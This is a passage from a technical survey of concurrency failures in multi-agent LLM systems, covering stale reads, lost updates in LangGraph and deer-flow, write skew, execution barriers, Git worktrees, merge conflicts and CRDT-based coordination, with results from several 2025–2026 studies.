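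A causal cascade occurs when the system aborts an operation but keeps another that relied on it, directly or through other operations. Khan ran a live version in which a planner agent wrote a plan for a support ticket, an executor read it and recorded a result, and a supervisor decided whether to retract the plan. Without protection, every retraction left behind a result based on a withdrawn plan, because nothing in that version removed the executor's work. A database would abort the executor's operation too, but that would not undo an email the executor had already sent to the customer.

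A split view can occur only when shared state has more than one copy. Suppose a team's memory is copied on two servers, and an operator records on one of them that all releases are on hold. Agent A reads that server and waits. Agent B then reads the other server, which has not yet received the change, and releases its software. B's information was out of date before its inference began. The store is at fault. If it were linearizable, no read that started after A had read the new value could return the old one. Split views cannot arise in Khan's main model, which has a single store, so Khan treats them in a separate proof.

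Agents can avoid some of these failures by exchanging messages instead of editing shared data. Khan points to AutoGen, a framework in which each agent keeps its own state and sends messages to the others. AutoGen has no built-in shared field for two agents to overwrite, so this kind of lost update cannot happen there. But messages can still arrive too late. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent broadcasts a plan, another sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction reaches it.

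### What older theory did not assume

Khan calls the phenomena classical and claims no new theory of concurrency, but considers it new that agents combine three features the older theory did not assume.

An agent's generation phase is long, and during it no lock or snapshot protects what the agent has read. Rechecking all of it takes a lot of work. The list of tools can also change, so the agent may no longer be able to carry out its plan, just as the facts behind the plan may no longer hold. Many effects, such as payments and emails, are irreversible.

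All of these features have some precedent. As Khan acknowledges, database researchers developed sagas, which pair each step with a compensating action, for jobs that run too long to be a single transaction. One could also treat the list of tools as another shared item, which would make a phantom tool a kind of stale read. The case for applying existing theory with different assumptions about time and cost is therefore stronger than the case for a separate theory.

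Mraz and colleagues add two differences. First, a database transaction reads from a fixed schema, whereas an agent's read set is whatever enters its context, which nobody knows in advance. Second, a database can abort a transaction and run the same program again, but an agent that starts over may produce a different plan and repeat effects that have already occurred.

### Lost updates in existing software

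Khan reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. A bug report from May 2026 described a to-do list that was visible while the agent worked but disappeared when the run finished.

The cause was the way deer-flow used LangGraph, the framework from the tool-reordering test. LangGraph keeps an application's shared state in named fields, and each step of a workflow returns an update for the fields it changes. A developer can attach a reducer to a field, a function that combines the update with the existing value. Without a reducer, the update replaces the value. The documentation page *thread state* shows that deer-flow's `artifacts` list has a reducer that merges updates, but `todos` has none. Earlier steps had built up a to-do list in `todos`, and the user's screen had displayed it. A later step then returned an update with `todos=None`. LangGraph replaced the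 whole list with `None` and reported no error.

Khan repeated the sequence in LangGraph with two to-do items and no language model, and both items disappeared. They survived once Khan added the reducer that deer-flow's developers had written as a fix. But the reducer conflicts with TodoListMiddleware, a LangChain component that declares the same field with an incompatible type, and LangGraph rejects the combination. Removing the reducer brings back the original bug, so a lasting solution requires every component to use the same definition of the field.

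In the deer-flow bug, the later step always runs after the earlier ones, and its empty value erases the list regardless of what that step had read, so the bug isn't strictly a race condition. Khan groups the bug with stale overwrites but does not claim that it meets the exact condition for stale generation. The case shows that a popular framework can discard accumulated work by default, but it is not evidence that agents often race in production.

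Khan tested Letta, a platform on which several agents can share a block of memory, by giving four GPT-4o agents overlapping work. All four were told at the same time to read a shared plan and append their next step. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared. An average of one per round survived, as one would expect if each agent saved its own version of the block and the last save replaced the others. Letta's documentation warns of this danger and advises developers to have each agent write to a separate section.

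Reducers protect only the state that LangGraph itself manages. In the LangChain forum thread *Are people hitting race conditions in multi-agent LangChain setups?*, someone involved in LangGraph's development replied that agents changing an external database or file must rely on that system's own protections. The developer who started the thread described two agents editing the same code repository. The program built without errors, but part of a feature was missing when the team ran it. They found the cause by comparing what each agent reported completing with what was left in the repository. The developer had a commercial interest in the problem, as they were building a product to prevent such conflicts, but the account shows that a successful build does not rule out a lost update.

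### The inference window and the number of agents

The earlier estimates of how often state changes during an inference window came from a simple model, which is an illustration and not a measurement. It assumes that relevant changes arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate *r*. Divide the time *T* since the agent's read into *n* short slices. Each slice passes without a change with probability of about 1 − *rT*/*n*, so the probability that all of them do is about (1 − *rT*/*n*)^*n*. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−*rT*). The chance that the read is stale is therefore

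P(stale) = 1 − e^(−*rT*).

At the earlier rate of one change every ten minutes, the chance of a change is about 0.3 per cent during a two-second window and about 26 per cent during a three-minute window.

The relevant window starts when the agent last read the item, which may have been many inferences ago. *S-Bus* (2026), an earlier paper by Khan, reports that only 26.1 per cent of the pieces of state that influenced an agent's reasoning at a given step had been fetched during that step. If an agent relies on a value it read seven steps earlier and each step takes 30 seconds, the window is three and a half minutes long, and the chance that the value is stale is about 30 per cent.

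The rate *r* also has to include changes to everything the agent relies on. If thirty files each change once every five hours, there is one change every ten minutes on average. An agent that reads many files before it acts can therefore face a high risk even if each file rarely changes.

Adding agents raises the rate further. If each of *N* agents makes changes at rate *r* to something the others rely on, each agent is exposed to changes from *N* − 1 others, and the formula becomes 1 − e^(−(*N*−1)*rT*). The table assumes each agent makes one such change every ten minutes.

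| Number of agents | Stale after 2 seconds | Stale after 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 70% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 93% |
| 20 | 6.1% | 99.7% |

As long as the risk for each action is small, it grows in proportion to *N* − 1. The number of stale actions per hour grows faster, roughly in proportion to *N*(*N* − 1), because a larger team also takes more actions. Going from five agents to ten multiplies that number by about 4.5.

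A stale read does harm only if what changed matters to the action. Zheng and colleagues tested this with simulated agents that waited 0.3 seconds between reading a database record and changing it, while 16 other programs made random changes. Those changes affected about three quarters of the attempts. When 10 per cent of the changes were harmless, 66 per cent of unprotected writes were unsafe. When half were harmless, 38.5 per cent were unsafe. Estimating the chance of a wrong action, rather than of a stale read, therefore requires counting only harmful changes in *r*.

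The weakest part of the model is its assumption that agents choose files independently, because agents working on the same task tend to need the same files. Even if they chose independently and uniformly at random, collisions would be common. If each agent picks one of 50 files, the chance that at least two pick the same one is about 19 per cent for five agents and 62 per cent for ten. *AgentRoom* (2026), which presents a shared workspace for coding agents, treats the independent case as a lower bound for this reason. The bound holds for agents that choose their own work, but a planner can bring the collision rate below it by assigning each agent different files.

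Timing can also break the assumption, making the formula's estimate too low or too high. Agents that start together often read and write at about the same times, which makes overlap far more likely than the formula suggests. When changes come in bursts unrelated to an agent's reads, overlap can be less likely than the formula suggests, because several changes may fall within one window and leave many other windows with none. If a scheduled job makes one change exactly every ten minutes, a randomly placed three-minute window has a 30 per cent chance of containing a change, and every window longer than ten minutes contains at least one.

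## Fixing the order in advance

Agents cannot interfere with one another if they never work on the same state at the same time. A developer can arrange this by deciding in advance when each agent acts or what state each agent may access. Some developers go further and argue that only one agent should make changes in most agent work.

### The single-writer argument

The best-known argument for this view comes from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) considers an agent that splits a task into parts, starts a subagent on each and combines the results. His example task is to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent misreads its assignment and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. The main agent then has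 to combine two parts that were each built on a misunderstanding.

Yan argues that giving each subagent the original task as well would not be enough, because in a real product the details that matter are scattered through a long conversation and the tool calls made while planning. Yan therefore wants agents to share their full histories. But two subagents running at the same time still cannot see each other's current work. Yan writes that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results". For example, the bird and the background may come out in different visual styles.

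Yan recommends ruling out by default any design that breaks these principles. The simplest design that follows them is a single agent that does everything in sequence, with one continuous context. If the context grows too long, another model can compress the history into key events and decisions, though Yan warns that this is hard to get right. Human engineers work in parallel and talk through their conflicts, but Yan did not think the agents of 2025 could do this reliably.

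The two Flappy Bird failures have different causes. A subagent that misreads its assignment will build the wrong background even if it works alone. The clash of styles is close to write skew. If both subagents look in the project's art folder, find it empty and then add their own files, each has read something that the other then changes. If they had worked in turn, the second could have matched the first one's style.

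Cognition revised its position ten months later. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that some multi-agent designs now work in practice, and work best when "writes stay single-threaded and the additional agents contribute intelligence rather than actions". Two of these designs keep a single writer. In one, a review agent reads the code changes that Devin proposes and finds an average of two bugs per set of changes, about 58 per cent of them severe. The review agent works best when it has not seen Devin's context, which is an exception to the earlier advice to share everything. In the other, the main agent can consult a second model on difficult points.

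In a third design, a manager agent splits a large task among child agents, which carry out the pieces and report back. This design fits the rule less neatly because several children may write code, and Yan does not explain how the system keeps their changes apart. Yan still considers free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". Large teams of agents have built a web browser and a C compiler, but Yan points out that those projects had a simple test of success, which most software lacks.

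Both posts draw on one company's experience, and neither compares one writer with several on the same tasks. The bug counts are evidence that a second reader helps, but they don't show that a second writer does harm.

### Serial hand-off

With serial hand-off, one agent finishes before the next one starts. Lyu and colleagues describe two versions, in which the next agent either inherits the previous agent's context or starts with an empty one and reads the current state itself. An inherited context passes on the reasons for earlier decisions, but it may also contain values that people or other programs have since changed. Starting with an empty context avoids those old values but loses the reasons.

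Either way, the design makes the agents work one at a time, which rules out failures like the one in the canary deployment. The developer still has to choose the order where it matters, and serial hand-off doesn't protect against changes from outside the group of agents.

Running agents one at a time is slower because the total time is the sum of the agents' times. How much slower depends on how far the tasks overlap. Yang and colleagues cite MegaAgent, a multi-agent system that took 800 seconds on a job with groups of agents running in parallel and 4,505 seconds without, 5.6 times as long. Lyu and colleagues tested ten workloads in which agents competed for the same state, and their own method of coordinating parallel agents was only 1.4 times as fast as serial execution. The two figures come from different systems and tasks, but they fit the expectation that serial execution wastes the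 most time when tasks are independent and a fixed order is least necessary.

### Dependency graphs

A dependency graph keeps only the parts of a serial order that the work needs. Each step is a node, with an arrow to every step that needs its result. A step starts once all its inputs are ready, and steps with no path between them can run at the same time. With enough agents, the job takes as long as its slowest chain of dependent steps.

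LLMCompiler, a research system from 2023, applied this idea to tool calls. A model writes a plan in which a placeholder such as `$1` stands for the output of the first call, and the software starts each call as soon as it can fill in that call's placeholders. This method captures value dependencies but not state dependencies, which leave no placeholder in the later call's arguments.

CodeR, a 2024 system for resolving reported software bugs, used predefined graphs to organize agents with different roles. According to Yang and colleagues, it resolved 22 per cent of issues with its task graph and 10 per cent without it. Removing the graph also removes the plan, so the difference does not measure the effect of ordering alone.

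Even a correct graph can run steps in the wrong order where branches meet. A step with two incoming arrows might wait for both inputs or start when either one arrives. The default differs between the Strands Agents software development kits, so moving a graph from one kit to another could cause a report agent to start before the fact-checking agent has finished.

The main limitation is that someone has to know the graph beforehand. This is realistic for a job that follows the same steps every time, such as processing an invoice, but much less so for debugging, where an agent learns which files matter only by reading them. Frameworks offer some flexibility. LangGraph, for example, can choose the next step based on the current state, or start one worker for each item in a list whose length is unknown until the program runs. The developer still has to anticipate the kinds of step and the dependencies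 among them.

### Rounds separated by barriers

LangGraph runs its graphs in rounds, which it calls super-steps. LangChain, the company that develops LangGraph, divides each round into three phases:

1. In the plan phase, LangGraph selects the nodes to run. After the first round, these are the nodes whose inputs changed in the previous one.
2. In the execution phase, it runs all the selected nodes in parallel. Whatever a node writes to the shared state stays invisible to the others during this phase.
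3. In the update phase, it applies the writes from the whole round.

The boundary between rounds is a barrier, so no node in the next round starts until every node in the current one has finished. Microsoft's Agent Framework also runs workflows in supersteps.

An example from LangChain has four nodes that each add a letter to a list. A runs first, then B and C together, then D. B and C both read `['A']`, however fast either runs, and D reads `['A', 'B', 'C']`. The barrier thus keeps timing from affecting what each node reads, but it does not fix the order in which B's and C's additions enter the list. For developers who need a particular order, LangChain recommends storing the outputs in a separate field with a value to sort them by.

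A step can run twice when the branches leading to it have unequal lengths. Suppose B has a follow-up step, B2, before D, while C leads directly to D. The message from C reaches D one round before the message from B2, so D runs twice. If D sends an email, it sends two, the first based on incomplete results. Atomic Object's *LangGraph's Execution Model is Trickier Than You Might Think* demonstrates the double run and a remedy, a join edge that makes D wait for both B2 and C.

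Barriers also slow the job down, because each round lasts as long as its slowest node. Suppose one branch has a 10-second step followed by a 60-second step, and another has a 60-second step followed by a 10-second one. With a barrier between the steps, the job takes 60 + 60 = 120 seconds. A dependency graph without barriers would take 70 seconds. This delay grows with the number of agents. If ten agents have independent, exponentially distributed running times averaging one minute, the slowest takes about 2.9 minutes on average, so a typical agent spends most of the round waiting.

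Developers can't switch the barrier off. In *Bypassing Langgraph SuperSteps with Sub-graph*, albertchristianto asked how to rearrange the rounds and was told that the graph's edges alone determine which round a node runs in. Subgraphs are a partial workaround, because LangGraph treats a subgraph as a single node of the main graph, and the subgraph keeps its own rounds. Putting each of the two branches in its own subgraph would therefore bring the time back to 70 seconds.

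### Two nodes and one list

A small example shows how LangGraph combines writes. Two nodes investigate a slow website, and each reports its findings to a shared list that already contains the entry "disk nearly full".

```python
class State(TypedDict):
    findings: Annotated[list, operator.add]

def check_logs(state):
    return {"findings": ["errors in log"]}

def check_metrics(state):
    return {"findings": ["slow responses"]}
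```

The `operator.add` in the second line is the reducer. LangGraph calls it with the current list and a node's update, and it returns the two lists joined. Without a reducer, the line would read `findings: list`. The result depends on the reducer and the round in which each node runs.

| When the nodes run | Reducer | Final list |
|---|---|---|
| same round | `operator.add` | all three entries |
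| same round | none | no result, because LangGraph raises an error |
| `check_logs`, then `check_metrics` | `operator.add` | all three entries |
| `check_logs`, then `check_metrics` | none | "slow responses" only |

LangChain's *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE* explains that the error in the second row occurs because LangGraph cannot determine how to combine the two values. An error is better than a silent lost update. But the check applies only within a round, so in the last row the later write replaces the earlier one, as in the deer-flow bug. LangChain's *Build checklist for the Graph API* therefore recommends a reducer for every key that more than one node writes.

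A reducer also changes what a node should return. Without one, a node must return the old list plus the new entry to add to the list. If both nodes still do that after the developer adds `operator.add`, and they run in the same round, the final list has five entries and "disk nearly full" appears three times. With the reducer, an empty update also no longer erases the old entries, so LangChain provides a separate `Overwrite` instruction for replacing a value.

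### A rule that spans two keys

A reducer combines values for one key, so it cannot enforce a rule that involves two. Suppose a travel application has a budget of $1,000 and stores spending under two keys, `flights` and `hotels`, which both start at zero. A flight agent and a hotel agent run in the same round. Each reads both keys and sees that the full budget is available. The flight agent books a $700 ticket while the hotel agent books a $600 room. Each key has only one writer, so LangGraph raises no error, and the trip costs $1,300.

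This is write skew again. All the nodes in a round read the same snapshot, and LangGraph rejects two writes to the same key unless that key has a reducer. Its protection within a round therefore resembles snapshot isolation, which also allows write skew.

Storing both amounts under one key would let a custom reducer check the total, but LangGraph applies the updates only after the nodes have run, when the agents have already made the bookings. In a safer design, the two agents propose bookings in parallel, and a third node in the next round chooses a combination that fits the budget and pays for it. This follows Yan's rule because several agents contribute information but only one acts.

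### When one branch fails

Suppose B and C run in the same round, and B finishes but C fails. LangChain's 2025 guide *How to create branches for parallel node execution* describes the round as transactional, meaning that LangGraph applies neither node's update to the shared state. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, an application can preserve B's output by using a checkpointer, which saves the full state after each completed round and also stores the output of each node that finishes. When the application resumes, LangGraph reruns C but not B.

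A developer can trade some of this protection for speed. In `exit` mode, LangGraph saves nothing until the run ends, so a crash before then loses the intermediate state. In `sync` mode, it saves each checkpoint before starting the next round.

The transaction covers only the state that LangGraph manages. If B sent an email before C failed, the customer has the email even though B's update is missing from the state. If C changed something outside that state before failing, it may repeat the change when replayed, because LangGraph restarts a failed node from the beginning of its function.

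A node may even keep working after the run has failed. According to a reply in the LangChain forum discussion *Parallel Nodes*, Python cannot cancel a thread that has already started. If one node fails during a synchronous call to LangGraph, LangGraph reports the error, but the other node's thread continues in the background until it finishes. A developer who restarts the job immediately could then have two copies of the same work running at once. The asynchronous interface can interrupt the node, but only when the node next pauses to wait for something.

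Barriers also order work only within a single run. If two processes resume the same saved conversation, each has its own rounds, so the checkpoint store has to stop them from overwriting each other's progress. bharatnpti reports that a store can lack this protection and still pass all of LangGraph's conformance tests (*A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*).

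### Separate files for each agent

Dividing files among agents restricts where each agent writes instead of when it writes. Lyu and colleagues report that agent teams in Claude Code receive explicit instructions to work on separate sets of files. Agents that follow this rule can run at full speed without locks and cannot overwrite one another's files.

However, the rule covers only part of what independence requires. Let *R* be an agent's read set and *W* its write set. Agents A and B have no conflicts if three conditions hold:

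*W*_A ∩ *W*_B = ∅, *W*_A ∩ *R*_B = ∅ and *R*_A ∩ *W*_B = ∅.

Giving the agents separate files guarantees only the first condition, that they never write the same item. The other two require that neither agent writes anything the other reads. The canary case met the first condition but broke the other two. The agents in the `f_A` example also kept to separate files, and the program still failed.

Someone also has to decide on the division before the agents know what they will need to edit. Lyu and colleagues think this is often impossible, because an agent's plan takes shape as it works. Large software projects also have files that many tasks touch, such as lists of dependencies, numbered database migrations and shared tests like the one in the Django example.

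Developers can reduce the risk by having one agent define the function names and data formats that connect the parts before the others start. The others can then work in parallel without changing these definitions, which leaves fewer items that one agent writes and another reads. This also answers part of Yan's objection that the subagents acted on conflicting assumptions nobody had settled in advance.

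### Work that divides cleanly

Many tasks satisfy all three conditions. Twenty agents can each summarize or translate a different document without reading anything that another agent writes. Yang and colleagues, who argue for concurrency control, expect less risk in systems whose agents have separate inputs, where the quality of reasoning or planning may be the bigger constraint.

Research tasks are especially easy to divide among agents because they mostly involve reading. In 2026, Yan wrote that most multi-agent systems still limited their subagents to tasks such as searching the web or a code repository. Any number of agents can search a repository at once, as long as nobody changes it. If the main agent keeps editing while they search, their reports can be out of date when they arrive. According to Yan, Claude Code avoided this problem in June 2025 because its main agent never worked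 in parallel with a subagent.

It is hard to tell in advance whether a task will divide cleanly. Three bugs in unrelated services can probably go to three agents, but three bugs in one service may all come from the same function, which the agents discover only after they have started. Running the agents in turn takes somewhat longer, but running them in parallel on related bugs may produce three incompatible fixes, each of which works when tested alone.

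## Private copies and merging

Dividing the files in advance is difficult when nobody knows which ones each agent will need. Another approach is to give every agent a private copy of the whole project, let it change anything there, and merge the copies afterwards. Programmers have worked this way for decades with version-control software such as Git. This approach resembles optimistic concurrency control (OCC), where transactions also write to private copies, but merging involves a much weaker check than OCC's validation phase.

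When an agent works in a private copy, other agents can't change what it has read, however long its inference takes. Its information can still go out of date as other agents change their own copies, and conflicts appear only when someone merges the work.

### What a worktree separates

Git stores a project's history as commits, which are snapshots of all its files. A branch is a named line of commits. A programmer edits the files in a folder called a working tree, adds the changes to a staging area called the index, and then commits what the index contains. A worktree is an extra working tree attached to the same repository, usually with its own branch. Ten agents can each have their own worktree while the repository stores the history only once.

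According to Git's documentation, a worktree shares everything with the repository except a few files of its own. These include the index and HEAD, which records the current branch or commit.

Claude Code can give each session or subagent its own worktree. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that Claude Code stops an agent's editing tools from changing the main copy of the project but does not track what shell commands write. A copy command can therefore still put a file in the main copy unless permission rules or a sandbox prevent it.

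Worktrees separate only files. Hall (2026), in *AI agent collisions*, points out that agents on separate branches may still share a development database, a staging environment, a cloud account or a cache. If one agent's migration alters the shared database, every other agent's tests run against the altered version. Two agents that each start a server on port 8000 will also collide. Hall recommends separate databases and ports where possible, and a single writer at a time for anything agents must share.

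### Two writers on one index

In *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents*, Mikhalev (2026) tested what happens without separate worktrees. Two scripts ran at the same time in one working tree. Each repeatedly created a file in its own folder, added it to the index and committed. The other script's file ended up in 19 of 382 commits when there was no pause between adding and committing, and in all 333 commits when there was a 200-millisecond pause.

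The files got mixed up because `git commit` records everything in the index, including whatever the other script has added. In a longer run without a pause, 4 of 2,000 files were never committed. When each script had its own worktree, and therefore its own index, neither fault occurred.

Dividing the files gave no protection, even though the scripts never wrote to each other's folders. An agent that adds files with one tool call and commits with the next will usually pause between the two for much longer than 200 milliseconds. A developer who later reverts one agent's commit may also remove another agent's work. The experiment was small and used scripts instead of agents. Because every file was new, it did not test whether competing edits would merge.

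### A manager and isolated engineers

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes CAID, a system built around worktrees. A manager agent studies the project, draws up a dependency graph and assigns tasks whose prerequisites are already in the main branch. Each engineer agent works in its own worktree and must run the relevant tests before it commits. The manager then tries to merge the commit into the main branch. If the merge fails, the engineer that made the commit brings the latest main branch into its worktree, resolves the conflict there and submits again.

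Geng and Neubig compared this design with a single agent and with a team that shared one workspace. In the shared workspace, the manager assigned separate files and told the engineers not to interfere with one another. Agents reproduce a research paper in code for PaperBench and write Python libraries from a skeleton for Commit0-Lite.

| Benchmark | Arrangement | Score (%) | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
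| PaperBench | single agent | 57.2 | 66.8 |
| PaperBench | shared workspace, instructions only | 55.5 | 190.0 |
| PaperBench | one worktree per engineer | 63.3 | 168.3 |
| Commit0-Lite | single agent | 53.1 | 84.5 |
| Commit0-Lite | shared workspace, instructions only | 56.1 | 335.9 |
| Commit0-Lite | one worktree per engineer | 59.1 | 313.3 |

Isolation beat instructions on both benchmarks and took slightly fewer iterations. Instructions worked better on Commit0-Lite than on PaperBench. In Commit0-Lite, the skeleton shows the files and their dependencies, while in PaperBench the manager has to work out the structure from the paper, so it has less basis for dividing the work.

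The isolated team scored about six points higher than a single agent on each benchmark, but it used 2.5 times as many iterations on PaperBench and 3.7 times as many on Commit0-Lite. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it also took 15 per cent longer on PaperBench and more than twice as long on Commit0-Lite, partly because the manager merges commits one at a time.

The extra iterations might explain the higher scores. Geng and Neubig tested this by doubling the single agent's limit from 100 iterations to 200, which helped little and sometimes lowered the score. But the single agent usually stopped well before 100, so the higher limit didn't affect most runs. A stronger comparison would have let the single agent make several separate attempts and kept the best one.

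The manager's choice of tasks can also matter more than isolation. Two CAID runs on one library, minitorch, scored 8.7 and 34.3 per cent. In the worse run, the manager never assigned anyone to a file that much of the library depends on. Because runs can differ this much, isolation's three-point advantage over instructions on Commit0-Lite is weak evidence. The comparison also omits shared workspaces with technical protection, such as STORM's, which rejects stale writes. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) presents STORM's approach as better than worktrees.

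### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

The C compiler that Yan cited as a special case also came from agents with private copies. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks in early 2026 for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux and passes 99 per cent of most compiler test suites.

Each agent had its own clone, a full copy of the repository, and chose its own next task without a manager. To claim the task, it added a text file such as `parse_if_statement.txt` to the `current_tasks` folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git's synchronization forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it pulled the others' changes, merged them with its own, pushed the result and removed its claim. Carlini reports that merge conflicts were frequent but that Claude could resolve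 them.

A claim of this kind prevents two agents from taking the same named task, but different tasks can still need the same code. This was a minor problem while the test suite had hundreds of separate failures to fix, but compiling the Linux kernel was one large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so running 16 agents achieved no more than running one.

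Carlini solved this by dividing the failures among the agents. A new test program compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in those files, so the agents could work on different bugs in different files.

Late in the project, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini added stricter rules to keep faulty commits out and continuous integration, which runs tests automatically on new commits. The project shows that private copies can support a large team when an existing compiler and extensive tests define the correct result. It had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the copies contributed.

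### What a merge checks

Git normally combines two branches with a three-way merge. It finds their most recent common ancestor and compares each branch with it, region by region. If only one branch changed a region, Git takes that version. If both made the same change, Git keeps it once. If they made different changes, Git reports a conflict and leaves the choice to whoever is merging. It also reports a conflict if one branch edits a file that the other deletes, or if both create different files with the same name.

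All of these are textual conflicts, and a merge without any can still produce a broken program. Suppose `dates.py` defines a function `parse_date`. Agent A renames it to `parse_iso_date` and updates every existing call. In a separate worktree, agent B adds a file containing this code:

```python
from dates import parse_date

def due_date(invoice):
    return parse_date(invoice["due"])
```

Both agents' tests pass, and Git merges the branches without a conflict because no region changed in both. The combined program fails as soon as it loads B's file, since `parse_date` no longer exists.

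The Django case, where one agent deleted an attribute while another added a reference to it, is an example of write skew. A three-way merge compares the changes on the two branches but doesn't check what the agents read. It therefore gives roughly the same protection as snapshot isolation, except that it compares regions of text.

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, distinguish textual conflicts from two kinds that can remain after a clean merge. A build conflict prevents the combined code from compiling or passing static checks. A semantic conflict leaves code that compiles but behaves wrongly. In a compiled language such as Java, the renamed function would cause a build conflict. Python requires no such check, so the error appears when the program runs.

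Some semantic conflicts produce no error. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which agent A speeds up a price lookup by caching prices, and makes the existing update function clear the cached value. Agent B adds a bulk update that writes directly to the database. After the merge, a lookup returns a price of 100, and a bulk update then changes it to 80. The next lookup still returns 100 because B's function does not clear the cache.

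A test on the combined code could catch this, but neither agent had a reason to write one. A's tests don't cover bulk updates, and B's don't cover the cache. Running both sets after the merge is necessary, as Hall also recommends, but it finds only the faults those tests cover.

Knowing where a conflict is also isn't enough to resolve it. In one case from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents wrote parts of the same class, one storing its records in lists and the other in dictionaries. When a third agent merged the parts using the full specification, its version passed 30 of 31 tests. When it had only a conflict report that correctly identified all the mismatched types, its version passed two.

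### How often agents' changes conflict

The largest measurements concern pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes on the code-hosting site GitHub. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) simulated merging 107,026 pull requests written by agents into their target branches and found textual conflicts in 27.67 per cent. The rate was about 10 per cent for changes of around two lines and nearly 30 per cent for changes of around 25, which favors merging small pieces of work often. But the sample contained only pull requests that nobody had merged, so it probably overstates the rate for agents' pull requests overall.

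Xu and colleagues tested pairs of agent-written pull requests that were open at the same time. They could replay 716 merges, with one pair from each repository in each of two groups. Conflicts occurred in 19.8 per cent of pairs from the same product, such as two from Codex, and in 41.7 per cent of pairs from different products.

The two groups came largely from different repositories, so the difference between them does not show that different products work badly together. A later paper, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), compared both kinds of pair within the same 60 repositories. The rates were 28.3 and 43.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.078).

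They also found that 79 of the 167 conflicts were between pull requests that had not changed any of the same files. If agent A starts from Monday's version of the project and agent B from Friday's, their most recent common ancestor is Monday's version. B's branch therefore also contains everything that other people changed during the week, and A's edits may conflict with those changes. When the group rebuilt these pairs from a common starting point, all 48 that they could reconstruct merged cleanly. Starting agents from the same commit, or updating their branches before merging, would avoid many of these conflicts.

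Failures after a clean merge are harder to count. Xia and colleagues ran the same tests on each agent's change alone and on the two combined, and counted only failures that the combination introduced. They found one such failure in 834 runs based on pairs of real changes to Django, and 105 in 108 runs with tasks built to conflict.

Neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary work. The real pairs came from changes that human reviewers had already accepted, and the selection excluded pairs with textual conflicts. In the constructed tasks, a script altered a function that the agent had been told to use, so failure was almost certain. More usefully, a short message describing the finished change prevented the failure in 82 per cent of runs. That message was complete and accurate, but an agent halfway through its own work could not guarantee that its message would be.

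*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) let agents write their own messages. Two agents in separate workspaces each added a feature to the same project, and software then merged their changes. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. Messages reduced textual conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one failed case, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the parameter values that both features depended on.

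Those models date from 2025, but newer ones still make such mistakes. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a GPT-6.1 Sol subagent that called another subagent's module with an argument the module did not accept. The call made 34 tests fail until a third subagent fixed the module.

### Copies that always converge

A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) is a data structure with many copies that merge automatically, so no one has to resolve conflicts. Each copy accepts changes immediately, and any two copies that have received the same updates are in the same state, whatever order the updates arrived in. Researchers call this property strong eventual consistency. Collaborative text editors use CRDTs so that several people can type at once.

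In one common design, copies exchange their whole state and combine it with a merge function *m*, which must satisfy three conditions:

*m*(*x*, *y*) = *m*(*y*, *x*), *m*(*x*, *m*(*y*, *z*)) = *m*(*m*(*x*, *y*), *z*) and *m*(*x*, *x*) = *x*.

The first two make the order and grouping of merges irrelevant, and the third makes a repeated merge harmless. Changes must also only move the state forward, so that merging with an older copy can't undo them.

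For the counter that started at 100, each copy can store how much each agent has added instead of a single total. After A adds 10 and B adds 5, A's copy holds (10, 0) and B's holds (0, 5). The merge takes the larger number in each position, which gives (10, 5), and adding both to the starting 100 gives 115. This works because only A increases the first number and only B increases the second, so the larger value is always the newer one.

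But convergence alone does not prevent lost updates. Another common CRDT stores a single value and keeps the write with the latest timestamp. If A sets the counter to 110 and B sets it to 105, every copy ends up with the same number and one agent's addition is lost.

A text CRDT gives each character its own identifier, so two insertions at the same place both survive. *AgentRoom* points out that this guarantee covers only the characters. If two agents insert incompatible definitions of the same function, the merged file contains both and no longer compiles.

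### CodeCRDT

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) uses a text CRDT to let up to five agents write one program together. Their copies merge continuously, so each agent can see the others' work within a fraction of a second. One agent first writes an outline with gaps marked "TODO", and the others then claim gaps and fill them in.

To claim a gap, an agent writes its name beside it in a shared table, waits 50 milliseconds and then reads the entry. If its name is still there, it starts work. Pugachev proves that at most one agent holds each claim once the copies of the table have converged. But updates took a median of 50 milliseconds to arrive, and one in twenty took 200 or more. An agent could check before another agent's claim arrives, see its own name and start on a gap that the other agent is also filling.

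Pugachev ran six small web-programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50 times in parallel and 50 times in sequence. Parallel work was 21.1 per cent faster on a tic-tac-toe game, 39.4 per cent slower on a program that animates algorithms, and 13.1 per cent slower overall. On the three tasks that slowed down, the parallel agents wrote between 82 and 189 per cent more code. Measured per character, parallel work was faster on five of the six tasks, but a user still has to wait longer for a longer program.

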